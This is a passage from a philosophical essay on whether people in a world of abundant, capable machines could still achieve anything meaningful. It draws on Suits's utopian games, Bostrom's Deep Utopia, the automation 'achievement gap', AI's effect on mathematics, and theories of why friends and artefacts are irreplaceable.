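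Suits urged people to start inventing games for utopia at once, since chores, even done for pleasure, might not keep boredom away forever. Yorke replies that nobody can say what these games would be. He excludes Russian roulette and boxing because Suits's utopia allows no harm, and Diplomacy because its players have to lie to one another. He also rules out games of pure luck and games with a simple winning strategy, such as tic-tac-toe, because they would be boring. Chess might become boring too, because people with unlimited time and perfect information could learn the best moves.

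Yorke thinks a cultural gap keeps us from seeing what games remain. People who have always lived with scarcity are no better placed to devise entertainment for those who never have than a prehistoric stone-thrower was to invent Tetris. He concludes that we have no good reason to accept game-playing as the ideal of existence when nobody can describe the games.

Some of his exclusions seem too strict. A bluff in Diplomacy hardly wrongs an opponent who chose to play a game of bluffing. And as Gingerich's checkers players show, people can enjoy a game that a computer has solved if they don't know the solution themselves. Borge (2019), in *Suits' Utopia and Human Sports*, argues that Suits's thought experiment is irrelevant to understanding the sports people actually play. Even if he is right, existing sports still provide some evidence about utopia, because they show how readily people take up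 obstacles they could avoid.

A planner also doesn't need to list future games in advance. The modern shot put may have developed from a sport like stone-throwing without the stone-throwers designing it, and Yorke allows that utopian games could evolve in the same way. People with enough time could also invent their own. Yorke objects that designing games would itself be work, which a strict version of Suits's utopia excludes. But a planner has no reason to exclude this work, and many people would enjoy it.

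In *Bernard Suits on capacities*, Yorke (2018) gives a more sympathetic reading, in which good games draw out abilities that ordinary life leaves unused. Designers can discover these abilities by trying out rules and seeing what skills players develop. Yorke's doubts therefore count heavily against a finished blueprint, but much less against a continuing supply of new games. Nothing in present experience settles whether any supply could hold people's interest through an endless life.

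### The shortcut that stays open

Suits's carpenter could finish the house just by thinking about it whenever a joint gave him trouble. A carpenter who had no other way to get a house would keep going because he needed one. Suits's carpenter has to keep turning down an easier method, so his persistence might start to look like pretence.

Machines this powerful could also remove difficulty from sports. A basketball hoop is hard to reach only for some bodies, and Yorke points out that players could wish themselves into different ones before a match. They would have to agree to rules that limit what the machines could do for them. They might also ask the machines to make a game harder, for instance by making them forget the chess manuals they had read.

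But refusing a shortcut need not take much willpower. Golfers walk up to the hole without having to resist dropping the ball in by hand. On Suits's theory, this is because players have a lusory goal, such as winning or making par, besides the prelusory goal of getting the ball into the hole, and they can reach the lusory goal only by following the rules. Dropping the ball in by hand would achieve only the prelusory goal, which they do not want for its own sake. Likewise, the carpenter wants to have built a house. If he also needs somewhere to sleep tonight, he can order one house and still build another.

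This reply works for the second house because nobody is waiting for it, but it fails when other people need the result. Suppose a doctor could cure a ward full of patients by pressing a button, but chose to treat them by hand because that took more skill. She would be prolonging their illness for the sake of her own achievement. She should press the button, and if she wants to practise surgery, she will have to do it as a game in which nobody is ill.

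People who want firmer limits can disable the shortcut in advance. Mountaineers who agree to leave their oxygen cylinders at home choose that limit, even though they can't change their minds halfway up. If a planner removed the cylinders without asking, the climb would be just as hard, but the mountaineers would not have chosen the difficulty, just as a farmer without a harvester does not choose to work by hand. The planner could make difficulty truly necessary only by withholding help it could give.

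### Real and invented stakes

Suppose two climbers complete the same dangerous route with equal skill. A helicopter follows the first and will lift her off whenever she asks. The second is alone, and a serious mistake would kill her. They use the same holds and reach the same summit, so they score equally on a simple count of goals and means. Many people would still say the second climber had done more.

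Part of the difference may be that she faced a harder task, since she had to control her fear and could not stop when she was tired. Hurka similarly says that a five-foot putt is harder when it will decide the Open Championship than on the practice green. He thinks most people cannot feel serious pressure if they care about winning only while the game lasts, and need something more at stake, such as money or a career.

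Suits's utopia offers little of that kind. In a passage Yorke quotes, Suits says its inhabitants could play bridge but not poker. When everyone can have any amount of money, nobody minds losing a bet.

Abundance does not remove every stake, though. A machine can hand out money, but it cannot give a player the distinction of having won a final fairly, or restore a chance she missed after ten years of training. Teammates can still let one another down. Stakes like these could make a putt tense even in a very rich world, and poker players could compete for places in a tournament. Higher stakes also do not always improve a challenge. Ridge observes that when someone's life is in danger, overcoming the challenge is stressful rather than rewarding.

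Mortal danger is harder to supply. A planner could hide the helicopter, so that the first climber felt as much fear as the second and had to master it. Her psychological challenge would be real, but she would be mistaken about the risk. The trick would also stop working in a society with many climbers, who would notice that nobody ever died. Alternatively, the planner could let climbers refuse rescue, which would make the danger real, but some of them would die. A planner who respects people's choices might accept this, but it would be impossible in Suits's utopia, where no evil can befall anyone.

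The stakes also affect what a success accomplishes, and a planner can do much less about this. A helicopter crew that brings down an injured climber saves a life. In Hurka and Tasioulas, Hurka considers people in Suits's utopia who play at medicine or farming by following the same complex procedures as doctors and farmers today. If a button could cure the sick and produce the food, their activity would lack the further value of curing or feeding anyone. Hurka compares this with G. E. Moore's observation that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain. A planner could bring back the doctor's achievement only by leaving some people ill.

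### Challenge in bulk

Apart from these cases, challenge is well suited to mass production. Rules are very easy to copy, and millions of people can play chess at once without making anyone else's game easier. The main complication, as Yorke notes, is that difficulty depends on the player. A game that bores one person may be too hard for another, so no single game could suit everyone. Designers already deal with this by using handicaps and matching opponents of similar strength, and a planner with great resources could do the same on a larger scale.

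Games leave out achievements that depend on a need or danger that no rule created. Players can match a surgeon's skill and an explorer's persistence, but no patient needs that skill if a button can cure the illness, and players cannot discover anything new if computers already hold all knowledge. Hurka accepts that this is a real loss, but he thinks a world where people no longer need to work against hunger and disease may be better on balance, partly because it can still contain difficult achievements with trivial goals.

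## What is left to achieve when machines do everything better?

People who play games today also face illness, rent and unanswered questions, so they can always find something that needs doing. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what would be worth doing if nothing needed doing. He calls such a world "solved" and its condition "post-instrumental", meaning that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Suits had already imagined machines that supply every material good, but Bostrom's machines can also reshape people, so nobody has a practical need to work on their own body and mind.

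### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* distinguishes two ways in which human effort could become redundant, as the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains in a review. Redundancy is shallow when machines do almost all paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by developing a culture of leisure, in which schools and customs prepare them for hobbies, conversation, art, sport and spiritual life instead of jobs. According to Peter McCluskey's *Book review*, Bostrom is optimistic partly because retired people and children already live without jobs, and nobody regards this as a failure.

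A few jobs might survive even if machines could do everything humans do. In an interview with Johnathan Bi (2025), Bostrom suggested priests, prostitutes and politicians, because customers or voters may want a human in the role.

Redundancy is deep when people no longer have a practical reason even to improve themselves. Tiny robots could condition their muscles overnight, and an AI could edit Japanese into their brains. Bostrom told Bi that the editing would be extremely hard. A machine would have to read billions or trillions of connections between brain cells, work out what they encode, and then change them without damaging other memories or altering the person's character. He expects only a mature superintelligence to manage this, and until then people who want to learn will have to read, think and practise.

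Agatonović (2025) objects that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and value are tied to work. If work means paid employment, happily retired people are a good counterexample. If it means effort that somebody needs, the objection is more serious, but then it describes deep redundancy, the problem that takes up most of Bostrom's book.

The overnight robots and the brain editing give people results without the achievement. A person who wakes up speaking Japanese really does speak it, but has not achieved it, and no later technology could change that. People could therefore still achieve things under deep redundancy, but they would lose the usual reason to try, since most people who study Japanese do so because they want to speak it. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom compared practical needs to an insect's external skeleton,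 which holds its soft parts together. He wondered whether people without such needs would become "contented pleasure blobs".

### Bostrom's five answers

Bostrom has five answers, which he calls "five rings of defence", according to The Independent. Each adds something the previous ones lack. A reader's notes on the Goodreads page for *Deep Utopia* (2024) list them in order as hedonic valence, experience texture, autotelic activity, artificial purpose and sociocultural entanglement.

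Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that people dismiss hedonic valence, or pleasure, too quickly and that it might even be the most important element. Experience texture gives the pleasure some content, such as the beauty of a landscape or the elegance of a proof. He compared this with traditional ideas of heaven, in which souls contemplate God and feel love and happiness as a result. But a planner could supply both pleasure and texture to someone who never did anything.

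An autotelic activity is one that people do for its own sake, such as dancing in the kitchen. Many such activities need a goal, and people can create an artificial purpose by setting one for themselves. Bostrom's example is golf, where the goal rules out shortcuts, and he thinks people in a solved world could set themselves other goals of this kind.

Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, doubts that sport would survive highly accurate prediction. In his example, a computer can predict from a person's genes and training exactly how much they will be able to lift in a year. The contest would lose its suspense, and the winner might be whoever never missed a session. Weightlifting would be duller to watch, but the lifters would still have to train and lift the same weights, so the entertainment would suffer more than the achievement.

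Some people will still find artificial purposes fake, because nobody needs the golf ball to go into the hole. Bostrom's answer to them is sociocultural entanglement. In his simplest case, Anna wants Ben to have what he wants, and Ben wants Anna to do something herself, perhaps sing at his birthday. A machine could sing better, but it could not give Ben what he wants. Traditions can work the same way, since robots that performed a community's rituals would not be continuing its tradition. Bostrom's interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, added that a couple might be disappointed to learn that their friend had let an AI write a wedding speech, however good it was.

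Alexander finds some versions of this gimmicky. One person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb would prevent real sadness. The Goodreads notes describe a more extreme version, where a friend will fall into a pool of lava unless someone proves a theorem without AI. In both cases, someone creates a need so that someone else can meet it. Alexander's example of a grandmother who hoped her descendants would remember her is more convincing, because she did not form the wish in order to keep them busy.

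Entanglement therefore gives people purposes that machines cannot take over, and the best of these arise without anyone planning them. It does not guarantee achievements. Only a grandchild can light a candle as a grandchild, but lighting a candle is easy, so neither Hurka nor Bradford would see much achievement in it. A day of fasting or a year spent writing the family's history would be more promising as achievements.

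Bostrom suspects that people in a solved world would also notice "quiet values" that urgent needs now obscure, such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are always in the sky but become visible only after sunset. The Goodreads reader reasonably worries that people might be lowering their standards because they had nothing better to do, rather than discovering reasons that had always existed. The comparison with stars assumes that they would be discovering such reasons.

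### Meaning without making a difference

A person could have a purpose every day and still wonder whether their life had meaning. According to Hammerton, Bostrom approaches this problem using the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, which requires a meaningful life to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. People in a solved world seem to fail to meet this requirement, since everything good would exist without their help.

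Bostrom replies that people could still be oriented towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and that a solved world would give them better opportunities for this than the present one does. He asks why this isn't enough. One answer is that someone who admires a hospital has done less than someone who built it. But that comparison comes from a world with too few hospitals, and admiration is less clearly a poor response where everyone is already well.

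Another problem with the argument is that unnecessary effort may still produce something of value. Machines can replace people only in producing things whose value doesn't depend on who produces them. If Hurka and Bradford are right that achievements are good in themselves, a woman who teaches herself the cello adds something good to the world that no machine could have added for her. Metz might reply that a meaningful life has to produce value beyond the person's own accomplishments. That stricter requirement would exclude some lives that people now consider meaningful, such as a solitary mountaineer's.

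Bostrom also offers his own theory, which he calls meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose. According to the definition quoted on Goodreads, a purpose is the meaning of someone's life if and only if it is encompassing for that person, they have strong reason to embrace it, and the reason comes from a context of justification outside their mundane existence. A monk's devotion to God could meet all three conditions because it organises his whole life and, if his religion is true, he has a strong reason for it that does not come from his everyday concerns.

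These conditions require the monk to have a good reason, but not to make the world better. Alexander points out that people with vastly greater intelligence might find out which religion, if any, is true. The monk would no longer have a good reason if none were. If one were true, Alexander fears that worship would feel like filing a tax return. That would not matter much on Bostrom's definition, since certainty about God would strengthen the monk's reason even if it spoiled the mystery.

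Hammerton considers the theory a plausible contender but complains that Bostrom does not defend it systematically against its rivals. He also thinks Bostrom needs to explain how to weigh different kinds of value before he can say that rich experiences would make up for a loss of meaning. He adds that Bostrom never returns to the practical reasons he gives at the start for studying deep redundancy, so some readers may not see why the problem deserves a long book. One of those reasons is that extreme cases can reveal what people value, as a particle accelerator reveals what matter is made of. That reason seems sound even if no solved world ever comes about, because extreme cases separate things that usually occur together, such as having a skill and having worked for it.

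Bostrom briefly mentions that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. McCluskey thinks this simpler response is a stronger argument than the main ones and would have liked to read more about it. It could reconcile people to a life without purposes, but it wouldn't give them any achievements.

### When the discoveries run out

Artificial purposes are renewable, since people can always start another round of golf. Bostrom worries that discoveries could run out, but whether they could depends on what counts as a discovery. The Goodreads notes describe the loosest sense, in which a person discovers something whenever they learn something new. Such discoveries will never run out, because anyone can count to a number that nobody has counted to before, or record the random behaviour of particles.

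Stricter definitions might require a discovery to be the first of its kind, useful, or significant, as when someone unites two large fields of mathematics. They might also require the discoverer to take the most direct route instead of one that makes the process last longer. For someone who insisted on all of these conditions, the supply of qualifying discoveries would be finite, and people could not make it last longer by choosing slower routes.

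The scarcity is worse in a large population. Suppose a science contains a thousand truths important enough to count. In a population of a billion, at most one person in a million could be the sole first discoverer of any of them, and doubling the population would halve that fraction. A planner who doubled the population could double the number of cellists but not the number of first discoveries.

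Bostrom told Bi that people with very long lives might not want all the answers at once. Ignorance could become scarce, and they might make the supply of mysteries last by saving some for special occasions. This would work only for questions whose answers nobody needs, since holding back a cure for cancer in the same way would be monstrous. And if the machines already knew the answers, people who worked them out unaided would be rediscovering them, like a student who proves Pythagoras's theorem without having seen a proof. Her reasoning may be as difficult and skilful as the original, but it adds nothing to what others know.

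In other passages quoted in Alexander's review, Bostrom observes that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be as good as one from a century earlier. He also thinks that life after all growth had stopped need not be monotonous, and compares it to a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns from a fixed set of rules. Both passages are persuasive about enjoyment, but neither offers a substitute for first discoveries. Perhaps little needs replacing, since according to the Goodreads notes many people never make a discovery in the strictest sense, and their lives still seem obviously worthwhile.

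### The achievement gap

Long before machines make all effort redundant, they may take over the parts of a job that let people achieve something. *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) begins with Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go champion. In 2016 he lost a match 4–1 to AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind. When he retired in 2019, he said that even if he became number one, he would not be at the top.

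Danaher and Nyholm use four conditions to judge how great an achievement is:

- The output should have value, although a neutral output such as winning at Go can also count.
- The person should have caused it by more than luck. A lottery winner buys the ticket but does not achieve the wealth.
- The person should have committed something costly to it, such as effort, time or years of training.
- The person should have acted voluntarily. Someone who runs a marathon at gunpoint still achieves something, but perhaps less.

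The four conditions are factors to weigh together, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Lee's case is hard to fit to them because AlphaGo didn't make his later games against human opponents any less skilful, demanding or voluntary. He had lost his rank, which isn't one of the four conditions, though it matters on Dunkle's competition account if machines count as competitors.

The conditions fit ordinary workplaces better. Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation weakens the first three conditions even when people keep their jobs. Workers who maintain the machines resemble a touring musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but less valuable than the performance. Workers who follow a machine's instructions, such as warehouse staff whose scanners set their routes, no longer have to plan anything. Supervisors fare best, since they still design the product. But AlphaGo's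 designers did not work out its winning moves, because the program learned to play in ways that surprised them.

Hurka's scoring illustrates how large the loss can be. The director who ran her whole production reached seven linked goals, worth 17 units. If she tells a machine to stage the play instead, and giving the order counts as a goal, she reaches two. The order scores 1 and the performance scores 2, because the order was a means to it, for a total of 3. Even this is generous, since it credits her with the machine's success.

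Danaher and Nyholm suggest several remedies. Employers could emphasise other rewards of work, such as autonomy and good company, or encourage workers to take pride in their team's achievements. They could also leave workers a creative part of the job, such as carving their own designs into tables built by machines. People could also look for achievements outside work, in sport, art and family projects, although Danaher and Nyholm warn that machines may open gaps there too.

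They also call the achievement gap the positive counterpart of a responsibility gap, which arises when an autonomous machine causes harm and nobody is clearly to blame. Daniel Tigard rejected the comparison in 2021, arguing that the two problems have different structures. But as Scripter (2024) notes in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Tigard concedes that automation may deprive people of opportunities to achieve something at work, so his objection concerns how to classify that loss.

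Scripter's own objection is more damaging. He separates a weak thesis, that automation will create some gaps, from a strong thesis, that it will leave fewer opportunities for achievement at work overall. He accepts the weak thesis but thinks Danaher and Nyholm have not established the strong one, because automation can also create opportunities.

Scripter's main example is medical diagnosis. If an AI can recognise cancers better than specialists, the specialists lose an achievement. But a rural doctor with the same AI may now save patients who would have died. Scripter calls this achievement spread. Doctors who spend less time on diagnosis can also spend more on surgery or on comforting patients, which he calls an achievement swap. An economist told him that software had taken over the tedious calculations in statistics, freeing researchers for the difficult and more enjoyable work of building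 models.

Hurka's scoring can also represent swapping old tasks for new ones. If machines take over the four bottom-level tasks, the director's score for one play falls from 17 to 5. Suppose she uses the time she saves to direct two plays for a festival. Each play scores 5 and the festival scores 7, which brings her total back to 17. With three plays, she would reach 25.

Scripter also thinks that Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe the warehouse. Choosing a route between the shelves was never much of an achievement, and carrying goods at speed all day is still hard. The scanner's real harm is that it monitors and directs the workers, which he calls an autonomy gap. A manager who saw only an achievement gap might give the fastest worker a prize and leave the surveillance in place.

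Scripter's case against the strong thesis depends on machines leaving something difficult for people to do. He imagines a healer who cures any illness with a touch, and a company that sells the same power to everyone. He agrees that medicine might then no longer be an achievement, but replies that AI will not make it so easy in the near or middle term. That is a fair reply to Danaher and Nyholm, who were writing about jobs, but it does not apply to Bostrom's solved world, where machines do make things that easy. People there could still choose to do hard tasks themselves, but Danaher and Nyholm hold that arbitrary difficulty does not make an achievement greater. A person who turned down the machine would need a reason for doing the task by hand, as golfers have for playing by the rules.

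### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians are already facing a version of this problem. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. In November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that in about six weeks he and the company's model Claude had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which implies the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis. According to *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), from the Chinese outlet DeepTech, the proof is about 17 million lines of code, which a computer has checked line by line but people do not yet understand.

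Hurka's parallel between knowledge and achievement helps show what mathematicians have gained and lost. They now have excellent evidence that the hypothesis is true, so in one sense they know it. But they do not yet understand why it is true, and most of them had no part in finding out. They can no longer be the first to prove it, though they can still work to understand the proof.

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), by three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is an anonymous survey of younger mathematicians at almost 60 institutions. DeepTech reports that 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers replied, before the news about the Riemann hypothesis, and that nearly 70% had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. More than half of those who used AI in their research did not like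 using it, yet over 60% paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes the spending mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

These answers are good evidence of distress about careers but weaker evidence about the value of doing mathematics. The questionnaire spread informally, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer it. More importantly, a student may leave because jobs are scarce or because proving theorems no longer seems worthwhile, and the 70% figure does not separate these reasons. Someone with a guaranteed income might happily keep proving theorems that a machine could prove in an hour.

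The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have had to decide what they still want from human authors. The programme committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The 2027 call for papers limits each author to five papers and requires every listed author to be human. The public list of submissions still reached 1,665, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years.

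STOC authors also have to explain their work in a 20- to 30-minute video. The *Author Video Instructions* ask them to describe the problem, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. AI may help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk on camera. Reviewers need not watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

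The rule shows that the committee now treats understanding as separate from a correct proof. But the committee's stated reasons are to control the number of papers, keep their quality high, and avoid talks by speakers who cannot answer basic questions. Someone who thought understanding had no value in itself could support the rule for these practical reasons.

Etingof and Gerovitch go further and want mathematicians to replace an "ownership culture" built on being first and publishing papers with one that prizes understanding, judgment and communication. Universities would rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when hiring. In Scripter's terms this is an achievement swap, and it looks like a good one, because understanding a hard proof takes skill and effort whoever found it. Understanding also suits a large population better than discovery does, because any number of people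 can understand a theorem that only one person or team can be the first to prove.

Judging authors by their talks instead of their proofs is safe for now, because machines can write a proof but cannot give a person an understanding of it. The brain editing that Bostrom imagines would let machines implant that understanding directly. An author could then give a faultless talk about a proof they had never studied, and reviewers would have no way to tell.

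## Could a duplicate take a friend's place?

Bostrom imagines a machine that could read a brain closely enough to add knowledge of Japanese to it. Such a machine could probably also record enough to build an exact copy of the brain, so a civilisation with these machines could try to replace anyone. Christopher Grau, in *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* (2004), asks readers to imagine this happening to a friend they love deeply. She moves to another planet exactly like Earth, where she will pursue the same plans with the same success, but her old friends will never have contact with her again. An exact duplicate, created just before she leaves, takes over her job and other responsibilities.

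In Grau's example, a duplicate with all of a friend's qualities takes her place, and the swap harms neither woman. Grau still expects most people to find it disturbing. He then reverses the case, so that the friend stays and continues the friendship with a duplicate of the reader. If the friend didn't mind, the reader would have some reason to doubt that she had ever loved them.

### Loving someone for their qualities

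People often explain a friendship by listing the friend's qualities, such as kindness or a sense of humour. But if those qualities are the reason for the friendship, there is equally good reason to befriend anyone else who has them, and better reason to befriend someone kinder and funnier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* calls this the problem of fungibility. A thing is fungible if something relevantly similar can replace it without any loss of value, and one ought to "trade up" from a fungible friend when a better candidate comes along. Saying that people love their friends for no reason avoids this problem, but it makes love look arbitrary, and it is then hard to say what mistake someone would make by accepting a duplicate.

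Some philosophers have accepted that love is for qualities. In Plato's *Symposium*, as Grau recounts, the priestess Diotima describes a lover who starts with one beautiful body, realises that others are just as beautiful, and eventually leaves individuals behind to love goodness itself. Pascal argued that smallpox can destroy a woman's beauty without destroying her, so a man who loves her for her beauty does not love her. The same goes for her judgment and memory, which she could also lose. Since nobody could love a soul without qualities, Pascal drew the bleaker conclusion that people never love anyone, only qualities.

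Grau thinks Pascal overlooked a third possibility, which he takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. A table is the particular thing that has qualities such as being wooden and brown, not a bundle of those qualities or a featureless thing underneath them. Similarly, a person can love the particular woman who has the beauty and the judgment. This explains what people love, but as Grau admits, it doesn't explain why they should stay attached to one individual when another has the same qualities, since a reason that applies to one case normally applies to others like it.

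If no two people are quite alike, a friend may be safe from replacement in practice, but only by luck. The philosopher David Velleman compares this to a job description so specific that only one applicant happens to fit it. A civilisation that could copy people could produce more applicants who fit.

### Worth, care and shared history

Harry Frankfurt accepted that love needs no reasons. He saw love as unconditional care for a particular individual. This care has causes, and once it exists it creates reasons, such as a parent's reason to sit up with a sick child. A duplicate is not the individual the parent cares about, so it can't take that individual's place. According to Grau, Frankfurt imagined meeting an exact duplicate of his daughter. He was unsure how he would respond, but he would not conclude that his love for her had been a mistake based on the belief that there was nobody like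 her.

Nora Kreft challenges this view with a story about two small children. Ada's parents receive an offer to exchange her for Eva, who has every quality they value in Ada and also sleeps better. Ada would do well in her new family and is too young to know what is happening. Suppose her parents accept in a moment of confusion. Kreft thinks that when they come to their senses, they will feel guilty towards Ada as well as heartbroken, even if she is better off. Frankfurt can explain the heartbreak, since the parents have acted against what they care about most. He has more trouble explaining the guilt, because on his view they seem to have let down only themselves. He might answer that caring about a child includes caring about how one treats her, but this assumes that treating her as exchangeable is treating her badly, which is what Kreft wants him to explain.

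Velleman can explain why a duplicate could not take a friend's place. He borrows Immanuel Kant's distinction between price, which allows a thing to be replaced by an equivalent, and dignity, which a person has and which admits of no equivalent. Velleman holds that love responds to this worth by disarming the defences people normally keep up against being moved by one another. On his view, a friend's walk or way of sipping tea matters because it expresses her worth as a person, not because she walks or sips especially well.

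Every person has this worth, including the duplicate, but Velleman denies that this makes people interchangeable. He distinguishes judging a value from appreciating it. People should judge that all persons have the same value, but they should appreciate it in each person by refusing to compare her with substitutes. The duplicate therefore deserves love as much as the original did, and for the same reason neither can replace the other.

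This explains why it is wrong to treat anyone as replaceable, but not why a person's departure hurts her friends much more than it hurts strangers who respect her equally. Velleman's discussion of a well-known rescue case points to what is missing. A man can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. Velleman agrees that the man should save his wife, but thinks the reasons are the couple's commitments and shared history, and have nothing essentially to do with love. In Velleman's view, if the man hesitates, his wife should ask "What about us?" rather than "What about me?"

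*On "Love as Valuing a Relationship"* (2007), a blog post about Niko Kolodny's theory, quotes his thesis that "one's reason for loving a person is one's relationship to her". On this view the duplicate can't take the friend's place, because although she seems to remember a friendship of twenty years, she came into existence this morning and has never met the people she remembers. The post argues that the theory has a "bootstrapping" problem as an account of what love is, but not as an account of what gives people reasons to love. The start of affection does seem hard for the theory to explain, since two people who have just met have little relationship to value.

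Jennifer Whiting separates the reasons for starting a friendship, which may be general qualities, from the reasons for continuing it, which include the friends' history of concern for each other. Wong, in *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love*, similarly looks for a theory that explains both why people love some individuals and not others, and why their love can outlast the reasons that started it. Wong argues that theories based on the beloved's qualities, or on her being a person, cannot explain both, and builds on Kolodny's work instead.

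The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a shared history can justify loyalty to a friend. If a friend goes through a bad patch and loses the virtues that made him attractive, the years of friendship may explain why people stick by him, but it is less clear that they justify doing so. Kreft objects that Kolodny's account also makes the loss of a loved one too easy to compensate for. If what matters is having a valuable relationship of a certain type, then parents who lose a child and later have another should be as well off as before. The new child may bring them great joy, but does not make up for the loss in the way that a new copy of a lost book can. Kolodny could reply that the parents valued that particular relationship and not just the type, but then he has to explain why they should, which was the original puzzle.

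Grau also looks to history, but gives it a different role. He describes a project then under way at a Texas university to clone a dog called Missy for her wealthy owners, at a cost of $2.3 million. Grau thinks the owners were not sentimental enough, although critics called them too sentimental. He writes a protest speech for Missy, in which she says that her owners appeared to love her even when she had a mangy coat and a tendency to incontinence. She suspects that they have been treating her like a toaster if they can transfer their love to any dog with her present qualities.

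The speech may be unfair to the owners, who accepted that the clone would not be Missy. A widow can want a second husband who resembles the first without thinking he would make up for her loss. But Missy is right about anyone who thinks the clone would leave them with nothing to grieve for.

Grau argues that some things have value for their own sake because of facts outside them, including their past. For example, a parent may treasure their child's crude drawing for its own sake and refuse a perfect copy. The history of what two friends have done and decided together cannot recur, and nobody else can have it, so nobody else can take the friend's place. Grau concedes that becoming attached to one person in this way is partly unreasoned, but denies that it is irrational.

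On Kreft's own, forward-looking theory, to love someone is to want an open-ended "deep conversation" with them, in which both people try to understand how the other sees the world and develop their views together. This conversation doesn't require words, so a parent and a small child can have one by looking at a beetle in the grass. Kreft agrees with Velleman that persons are irreplaceable, so treating the beloved as exchangeable wrongs her. Losing her also injures the lover personally, in a way it wouldn't injure a respectful stranger, because the lover wants something from her in particular.

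The duplicate is more of a problem for this theory than for those that rely on the past. The duplicate has the same perspective on the world as the original and could pick up the conversation mid-sentence. Kreft can say that the desire was for a conversation with this woman and no other. But to explain why that matters, Kreft has to rely on Velleman's claim about dignity, and the duplicate has dignity too. Kreft's theory gives people a good reason to get to know the duplicate, but a weaker explanation of why they should still miss the original.

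### One of a kind, or one and only

Grau's claim that history can make something irreplaceable also applies to objects. In *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, Bradford develops the idea mainly for works of art and historical artefacts. She first rejects the view that being one of a kind makes a good thing better. Philosophers who hold this view often mention rare stamps, such as the 1918 sheet of 100 American stamps printed with the aeroplane upside down.

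Most philosophers think there is always some reason to increase the amount of value in the world. If uniqueness adds value, there is always some reason to increase uniqueness. Printing more upside-down stamps wouldn't do this, because it would make them less rare. Painting a Stradivarius violin with green and white stripes would make it more distinctive, but nobody has any reason to do that. The most effective method would be to destroy similar objects. About 650 Stradivarius violins survive, so smashing 649 of them would make the last one unique. Bradford thinks there is no reason to do this, not even one outweighed by the loss of the other violins.

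Bradford rejects the suggestion that there is a reason to smash duplicate violins but it is too slight to notice. She argues that people would have far stronger reasons to protect the last Stradivarius than they now have to protect any one of the 650, which musicians carry around in taxis. She would take a bullet for the last one, but is not sure she would do so for one of several. If uniqueness added enough value to explain this difference, the reason to start smashing violins would be strong.

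Bradford's alternative relies on properties that nothing new can acquire. No new violin can have been made by Antonio Stradivari, for example, though a workshop can always make another one with a red varnish. Almost everything has some such property, even a penny with its own history of scratches, so she also requires the property to be part of what makes the thing good. She calls value that rests on such properties irreplaceable.

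Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, adds that the property has to be central to the explanation. The specks of dirt in a cloud may affect the colours of a sunset, but other specks would have had the same effect. Recent dirt could not replace the dirt in the surface of a 200-year-old chair, because it would make the patina fake.

In one of Bradford's examples, Nathan watches a beautiful sunset with close friends, one of whom is dying, and he knows that they will not be together again. Another evening could have the same colours but not the same company, which is central to what makes this one good. He has reason to savour it and make it last as long as he can. More generally, she argues that irreplaceable value calls for preservation because nobody can make more of it to order. If someone destroyed the Sistine Chapel, people would have reason to mourn it even if artists restored the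 total amount of value by filling a new chapel with better art.

A friendship of forty years seems to have this sort of irreplaceable value. No amount of money could supply one by next week, though a planner could introduce people to each other and wait. But two features of Bradford's account limit how much of a problem it is for a planner. First, she holds that irreplaceability does not itself add value to the world. A great new painting makes the world better because it is great, and its irreplaceability is a by-product. Second, she does not give irreplaceable value absolute priority. If a demon threatened to destroy a mediocre painting by the popular artist Thomas Kinkade unless someone agreed to live on thin gruel for life, she thinks the person should let the painting be destroyed.

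Bradford also doubts that her account fully explains the value of persons. That value seems to be the same for everyone and to rest on something all persons have, such as consciousness or rational autonomy, which new people acquire all the time. She distinguishes this value from the personal value that a friend or a child's drawing has for a particular person, which gives special reasons only to that person. Her theory therefore fits a friendship, which has an unrepeatable past, better than it fits the friend.

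### Keeping what exists

If irreplaceable things call for preservation, it may be right to keep something even when a replacement would be better. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends this attitude as a form of conservatism, a bias in favour of keeping what has value even when something of greater value could replace it. Cohen did not regard the bias as absolute. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the collection that contains the essay, distinguishes three grounds for it. A thing may have personal value because of its relation to someone, or it may have value as the particular valuable thing it is. People may also have reason to accept some things as given instead of always trying to shape them.

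Cohen's example of personal value was his eraser, which had become dingy and lost its shape over the years. In a passage Bradford quotes, Cohen says he would hate to lose it even if he could easily get another exactly like it. The second ground is a stronger claim, because it applies even to people with no personal connection to the thing. A stranger who had never visited an old library could still have reason to object to a proposal to pulp its books and build a slightly better library.

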